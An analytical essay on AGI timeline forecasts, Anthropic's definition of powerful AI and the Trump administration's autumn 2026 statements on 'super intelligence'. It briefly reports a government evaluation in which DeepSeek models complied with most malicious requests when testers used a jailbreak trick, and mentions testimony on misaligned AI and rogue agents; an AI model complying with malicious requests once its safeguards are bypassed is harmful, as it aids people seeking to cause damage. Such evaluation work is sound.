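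The argument is weakest where it moves from coding to the rest of research. A researcher also has to choose good experiments and notice which results matter, and AI agents lacked these skills in Epoch AI's tests of real work. Computing power might also limit the speedup, because a hundred thousand AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Kokotajlo seems to agree that chips matter a lot. He cited estimates that the two companies use about half of their computing power for AI research, and argued that cutting this to, say, 10% would slow them significantly. But if research depends so heavily on chips, adding AI researchers without adding chips may help less than he expects. AI might reduce the need for chips by choosing better experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

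Kokotajlo wanted the government to intervene to slow the race. Liu reported that senators were split over whether slowing down would give China the lead. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's 50% estimate and still agree with the senators who wanted to keep going.

Six weeks later, on November 10, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update," all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, the author with the shortest timeline had given a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029, which matches what Kokotajlo told the Senate.

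That is a big change. If the risk had been the same every month, a 50% chance over the 27 months to the end of 2028 would have meant about a 32% chance by the end of 2027. The new estimate is above 50%. The main evidence for it was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. It's reasonable to revise the forecast based on that, but data from one company can't show that the speedup will continue until people are no longer needed.

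### The forecasts so far

The forecasts below have deadlines. The last two come from the project's November update, not from testimony.

| Date | Speaker | Affiliation | Level of ability | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Saunders | Formerly OpenAI | AGI | Possibly by September 2027 | Open |
| June 25, 2025 | Clark | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met, with a few months left |
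| December 2, 2025 | Chhabra | Anthropic | Powerful AI | January 2029 | Partly met, with two years left |
| September 30, 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Automation of the whole AI research process | 50% by the end of 2028 | Open |
| November 10, 2026 | Update's authors | AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Open |
| November 10, 2026 | Update's authors | AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Open |

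Saunders said only that AGI could arrive by his date, so he won't have been wrong if it doesn't. A single outcome can't prove Kokotajlo's 50% estimate wrong either.

### Clark's forecast against Anthropic's definition

Clark's forecast is the first to fall due. "A country of geniuses" is hard to test, but Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the White House define powerful AI by four abilities:

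- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use all the interfaces that a person uses for digital work.
- It can work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when necessary, like a very capable employee.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

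In mathematics, AI has met the first requirement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

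Results on harder problems followed. Hobbhahn (2026) reported in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow, and that a computer had verified the result. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 2 Anthropic posted a counterexample by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Any one of these three results would make a human mathematician a candidate for the field's highest honors.

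But the definition refers to "most disciplines," and mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof, and a computer can check whether any of them work. These problems were also already famous, so nobody had to work out which questions were worth asking. A biologist has to choose a question and then wait for cells to grow. Clark's written statement mentions Claude models beating human experts on some hard questions about biological weapons, but answering questions falls far short of making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

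Computer science is a stronger case. Hobbhahn described a test in which Claude sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. Clark appears to have described the same test, since a 200% speedup is the same as a threefold one. By the same conversion, the experienced engineer achieved about a fivefold speedup, so Claude went from well below a good engineer to far above one in 11 months. The task has a clear score, which again makes it easier for AI.

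AI has largely met the second requirement, since agents can now use software and browse the web. The fourth is harder to judge. Sending commands to a laboratory robot is fairly easy, but there is much less evidence that AI can run a laboratory or factory well.

The third requirement is the most clearly unmet, since no model in Epoch AI's November tests worked to the standard of an employee. Hobbhahn also noted that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is fast growth, but people were still leading about three-quarters of the work at the company best placed to hand it to AI.

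By early December 2026, no public model met Anthropic's full definition of powerful AI. Clark's boldest prediction, that it would arrive at the end of 2026, will probably prove slightly too early. His written prediction allows until early 2027 and could well be right, because the internal models behind some of the proofs are stronger than any that outsiders can test. If Anthropic could already build powerful AI, the public might not find out until after that deadline.

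## What Trump, Vance and Bessent said about superintelligence in autumn 2026

President Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about AI repeatedly in autumn 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the industry. They said a lot about danger, policy and China but very little about how fast AI was advancing, and they gave no date for AGI. Trump made "super intelligence" the government's official name for AI, but the change was not based on any finding that AI had become superintelligent.

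### The administration's position in 2025

The administration set out its AI policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan describes AI as an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but it doesn't mention AGI or give a timeline. It comes closest to giving a date when it warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future," such as by helping with cyberattacks. That warning is mostly about danger, and it could prove correct even if AGI is never built.

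The White House already had Anthropic's forecast and could have adopted or disputed it. Leaving timelines out is defensible, because power plants and chip factories are useful whether AGI is two years away or twenty. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summed up the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations," which is a policy aim.

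Vance came closer to discussing speed in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome. Vance said he had read "AI 2027," which describes a rapid takeoff, but did not say whether he agreed with its dates. When Douthat asked about people becoming obsolete, Vance said new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. He gave the example of bank tellers, who took on other work after cash machines arrived.

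Vance's bank teller example works only if AI stays well short of AGI. Tellers kept their jobs because they could do things a cash machine couldn't, and AGI would leave far fewer such things. Vance was therefore assuming slow or limited progress, at least for the economy, though he didn't argue for it.

Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer was a fairly candid admission that the administration had no settled plan for the scenario he had just read.

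### "Hoax" and "Trojan horse"

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they would welcome a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted to make sure that AI's abilities didn't "get ahead of alignment and monitoring," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.) Altman meant that AI's abilities might improve faster than the methods for controlling them, but he didn't say how fast either was improving.

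Trump told reporters on September 13 that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI and that the technology would do "more good than bad." The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also posted that the only guardrails AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

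Trump's "hoax" remark is about danger. A person might dismiss the fear of extinction because they think AI is advancing slowly, or because they expect very powerful AI to be easy to control, but Trump gave neither reason. "Hoax" also implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon giving up a job at a leading company, although this shows only that Coxon was sincere, not that the warning was correct.

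Trump's other main claim was about China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, adding that the United States was "leading by a lot." The size of a lead doesn't show how fast either country is advancing. The idea of a permanent winner does suggest a view of progress, though, because in most technologies rivals catch up. It makes more sense if AI is about to become decisive, perhaps by improving itself faster than anyone else can follow. David Sacks had dismissed that possibility for companies in August 2025 because they kept overtaking one another. Trump may only have meant that the leader would earn more money and have a stronger military, which would require much less progress.

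Vance was more measured on the same day. He told reporters that the administration was "concerned" and that AI obviously had risks as well as benefits, but that any regulation should be done "smartly." He found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. Vance was presumably worried that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller competitors, which happens in other industries. One can check whether the proposed rules would do this by reading them and seeing who would have trouble complying. The companies' motives have no bearing on how fast their models are improving.

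PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington." But Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act urgently to slow AI development.

### The new name for AI

On September 22 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence." *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake and called the new name a "much more accurate term." He also promised to encourage AI and rejected global control of it. News outlets' transcriptions of the speech differ in places. Days earlier the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

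Trump came closest that autumn to making a claim about what AI can do when he said "much more accurate." Few people would disagree if he meant that AI is very clever, but the claim was false if he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, since the best public models still couldn't match ordinary employees in Epoch AI's tests.

Trump then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He signed the order on September 29, a week after the speech. Hours earlier, he had discussed AI's risks with nearly two dozen technology leaders at a White House lunch, according to *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (Hindustan Times,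 2026).

The order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* uses "super intelligence" to mean what Congress had already defined in law as AI, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." The order is therefore not announcing that superintelligence has arrived, though its title could be read that way.

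This definition has no threshold of ability, so an email filter that predicts which messages are spam and a streaming service that recommends films both count as super intelligence under the order. A system that was far better than people at everything would normally count too. But the definition refers to objectives that people set, so a superintelligence that chose its own goals might fall outside it.

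Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows, but existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one. The order therefore sets policy only on wording. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey also called the immediate change "linguistic." The order is not evidence that the government thinks AI has passed a particular level or expects it to soon.

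The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If it set a clear threshold, testers could check whether a system met it. Wiley's lawyers expected the proposal to draw on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he talked about economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that might hold innovation back. Those policy themes wouldn't help much in setting a threshold.

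The White House's other reason for the change, according to the fact sheet Stanciuc cites, was that the old name suggests the tools merely copy human thinking. This reason has some merit, since a model that finds a proof nobody had thought of is hardly copying one. But "artificial" can also just mean made by people, as in artificial light, which nobody considers less real because of its name.

Critics had two main complaints. The technology writer Lance Ulanoff argued in TechRadar that the name distracted from Trump's real message at the UN, which was that he didn't want AI regulated. Trump did pair the name with a promise not to regulate AI, which supports Ulanoff's argument. Lawyers had a more practical complaint. Federal agencies would write "SI" while state laws, company policies and international standards continued to use "AI," and organizations would have to work out when the two terms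 meant the same thing.

For anyone comparing forecasts, the bigger problem is that the government's term "super intelligence" no longer distinguishes today's AI from far more capable systems. In January a congressman asked Kratsios about planning for superintelligent systems, meaning systems far beyond today's AI. Under the new vocabulary, an official could truthfully answer that the government has hundreds of plans for super intelligence, including one for sorting mail. If an official later predicts "super intelligence" in every classroom by 2028, listeners will need to ask whether that means a homework chatbot or something far beyond today's AI.

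### The accord, Bessent and the Super Intelligence Force

Technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration on the day of the order, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump posted two pages signed by him and six industry figures, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

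That was a claim about policy, and it only partly fits his suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. If Vance thought the companies were using regulation to serve their own interests, a voluntary agreement with them deserved at least as much scrutiny as a law, because companies can help write the agreement and leave it when it becomes inconvenient.

Bessent criticized some in the AI community in an interview that Axios published on October 3. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He thought people at the AI companies had to take responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

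Bessent had a point, since no law forces a company to train its next model as soon as possible. Altman had partly agreed, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. But each company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff, and the most advanced models may then come from whoever is least worried. Bessent himself applied this reasoning to countries when he said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," and it seems to apply equally to Anthropic and OpenAI.

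He also treated some of the dangers as real. In September he had talked with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, about rogue AI agents and about non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. The United States planned to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Trump had said days before the interview that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. A warning system, like a hotline between rival militaries, could be narrow enough to satisfy both men, but they were clearly emphasizing different things.

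On October 4, less than three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI as a security matter, but the threat he had in mind could have been China, criminals or AI itself. The name doesn't indicate which, because under the order a "Super Intelligence Force" is an AI task force.

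### Trump's change of tone in November

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

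This was a shift from September, when Trump wanted no guardrail other than himself. The two November remarks are compatible if he meant light rules, such as voluntary testing, though "guardrails" and "robust" are both vague enough to cover almost anything. He had changed his position on AI's dangers and, slightly, on policy. He still hadn't said how quickly AI was improving, even though METR had just published its assessment of Anthropic.

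### What federal agencies have measured

The administration's most checkable claims that autumn were about the US lead over China. Bessent warned that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but come without guardrails. There is no agreed scale for measuring how powerful one model is relative to another, and the figure can make a gap look smaller than it is. If an American model completes 90% of the tasks on a test, a Chinese model that completes 80–90% as many would finish 72–81% of them and fail about two to three times as often.

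The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which grew out of the Biden-era AI Safety Institute, runs tests of this kind. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The gap between American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's best model therefore solved at most about 83% as many tasks as the American one, which is near the bottom of Bessent's range.

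The center also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The phrase "without guardrails" therefore exaggerates a real difference, at least for DeepSeek. The evaluation was a year old when Bessent spoke, and both countries had released much stronger models since, so it is only modest evidence for his figures.

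In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That date is the deadline for a Chinese goal, not a forecast of when AI will reach any level of ability, and China could meet it with AI that was still far from AGI.

Neither document contains an estimate of how fast the best American models are improving, and the lead over China is hard to interpret without one. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026. If the whole American industry were moving at the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month lead would represent 14 months of progress at the old pace, and China would be much further behind in ability than the same lead used to imply. Trump's "leading by a lot" could therefore be right about ability even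 if the lead is short in time.
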